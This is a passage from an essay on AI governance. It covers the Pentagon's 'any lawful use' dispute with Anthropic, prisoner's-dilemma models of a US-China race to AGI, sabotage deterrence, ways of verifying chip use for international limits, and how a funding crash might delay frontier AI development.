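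The Pentagon has a reasonable case. An elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and a commander needs to know that the software will work. Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. An "any lawful use" clause would also let the government judge what is lawful. A model trained to refuse to help with a coup would not violate such a clause, but the people ordering the coup would claim to be acting lawfully.

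Anthropic could afford to refuse because its Pentagon contract was only a tiny part of its revenue, though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A laboratory that depended on the government for $45 billion a year would have to accept the clause or close.

The appeals court's ruling may also affect laboratories that receive no state money. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon therefore has a reason to set fewer restrictions from the start.

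### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when this describes two countries racing to AGI. Each country chooses careful or fast development. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is careful, its chance falls to *x*. Fast development by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which stands for risks such as loss of control, misuse and war.

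The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by speeding up while its rival stays careful. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. Then the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table gives each country's expected payoff for a small and a large shared risk.

| | *c* = 5 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 70 each | 70 each |
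| One fast, one careful | 77 for the fast country, 53 for the careful one | 62 for the fast country, 38 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 65 each | 50 each |

When the risk is small, each country gains by speeding up, and both end with 65 instead of 70. When the risk is large, neither wants to speed up first, but each would still follow a rival that did, because 50 is better than 38. Careful development is then stable only if each country trusts the other and can check what it is doing.

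In the model, governments direct their countries' laboratories, which would be more accurate for state-funded projects than for today's companies. A government has more to lose from a national catastrophe than a company's shareholders, so it should set *c* higher. It also counts military power as part of the prize, so it may set *A* − *B* higher too. The pacing dispute was partly about these values. Amodei's warnings concerned *c*, while Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a very large gap between *A* and *B*.

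*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the two quantities rise together. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely. The race also increases the risk that the builders lose control of their system, or that its power undermines liberal democracy at home. The paper therefore calls the race a trust dilemma, shown in the right-hand column of the table. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, also rejects the prisoner's-dilemma label. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

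These conclusions depend on both governments seeing the risks in the same way, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may not happen. They also note that China may care more about using AI widely than about building the best model, in which case being second would be less harmful to China than to the United States.

Their model also allows for a race that lasts many rounds, with benefits from ordinary AI products along the way. If each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, careful development in the small-risk example becomes stable when it brings each country at least 0.8 more per round than fast development. During a boom, fast development probably earns more. If private returns failed, it would lose money, and a government that paid for the training runs itself would bear the loss. That could make restraint easier, unless the government valued each new AI model for its military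 uses.

### Sabotage

A rival government might try to stop a national project instead of outspending it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will sabotage any country's aggressive bid for AI dominance. If the bid succeeds, other states are at that country's mercy, and if the country loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. Rivals could begin by spying, then use cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and expect the threat to deter such bids.

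One objection to a Manhattan Project for AI is that a vast secret compound would be visible from space and would suggest to China that the United States was trying to dominate it. A commercial data centre looks less threatening because it mostly serves customers.

Deterrence of this kind requires rivals to recognise a dangerous project in time, which is difficult if the decisive advance is a new algorithm. They must also be able to damage the project without starting a war. A state would be harder to deter if it spread its training clusters over several sites or put some underground, as Emirati officials are planning for their largest AI campus. Its rivals might want to strike before it finished building.

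### International limits

State funding would reduce the number of parties to an agreement. If private money disappeared and only Washington and Beijing could pay for frontier runs, the two governments could limit those runs without first regulating a whole industry. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles in this way, partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

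Computing is also concentrated enough to monitor. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He describes how an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so a government could accept the check without revealing its secrets.

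This method works only for chips the auditor knows about, and a government can hide chips more easily than a company can. Belfield would punish rule-breakers by denying them more advanced chips. That would work against companies and most countries, but it would be a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design the chips, or China, which is learning to make its own.

Military programmes are especially hard to inspect. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a case in which rivals accepted limits because they recognised a common danger. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades after signing it. A company that broke such a treaty would have risked prosecution by its own government, whereas this programme was run by the government itself.

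State funding therefore makes an agreement easier to sign but harder to verify. State funding probably helps on balance if governments mainly want AI for their economies, because inspectors could then visit ordinary data centres. Once governments treat frontier training as a weapons programme, the secrecy probably outweighs the advantage of having few parties.

### Plans that rely on a funding shortage

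Some people who worry about rapid AI progress hope that a crash would give safety research and regulation time to catch up. If funding stopped rising for five years, training compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold, on the estimate discussed under Nesov's post. After those five years it would reach 5.4 times its starting level. Developers would have reached that level in sixteen months at the faster rate, so the funding plateau would delay them by about 3.7 years.

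If a strategic funder is willing to pay ten times as much as private investors, fast growth continues for the first two and a half years, and the delay over the five years falls to about 1.8 years. These figures cover only compute, and better algorithms would shorten both delays.

The shortage would also affect some developers more than others. Anthropic wants a slower pace but depends on customers and financial markets, while a military laboratory with a guaranteed budget could continue at full speed. The most cautious developers might then fall behind, and outsiders would know less about the remaining projects.

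Anyone who plans to use the time has to prepare before the crash. Officials who rescued an AI laboratory as quickly as the US government rescued AIG in 2008 would have little time to negotiate safety rules. Congress could decide in advance that any rescue must include outside testing, legal protection for staff who raise concerns and a board with the power to stop a training run. A register of advanced chips is also urgent, because many chips would change owners after a crash and governments could lose track of them.
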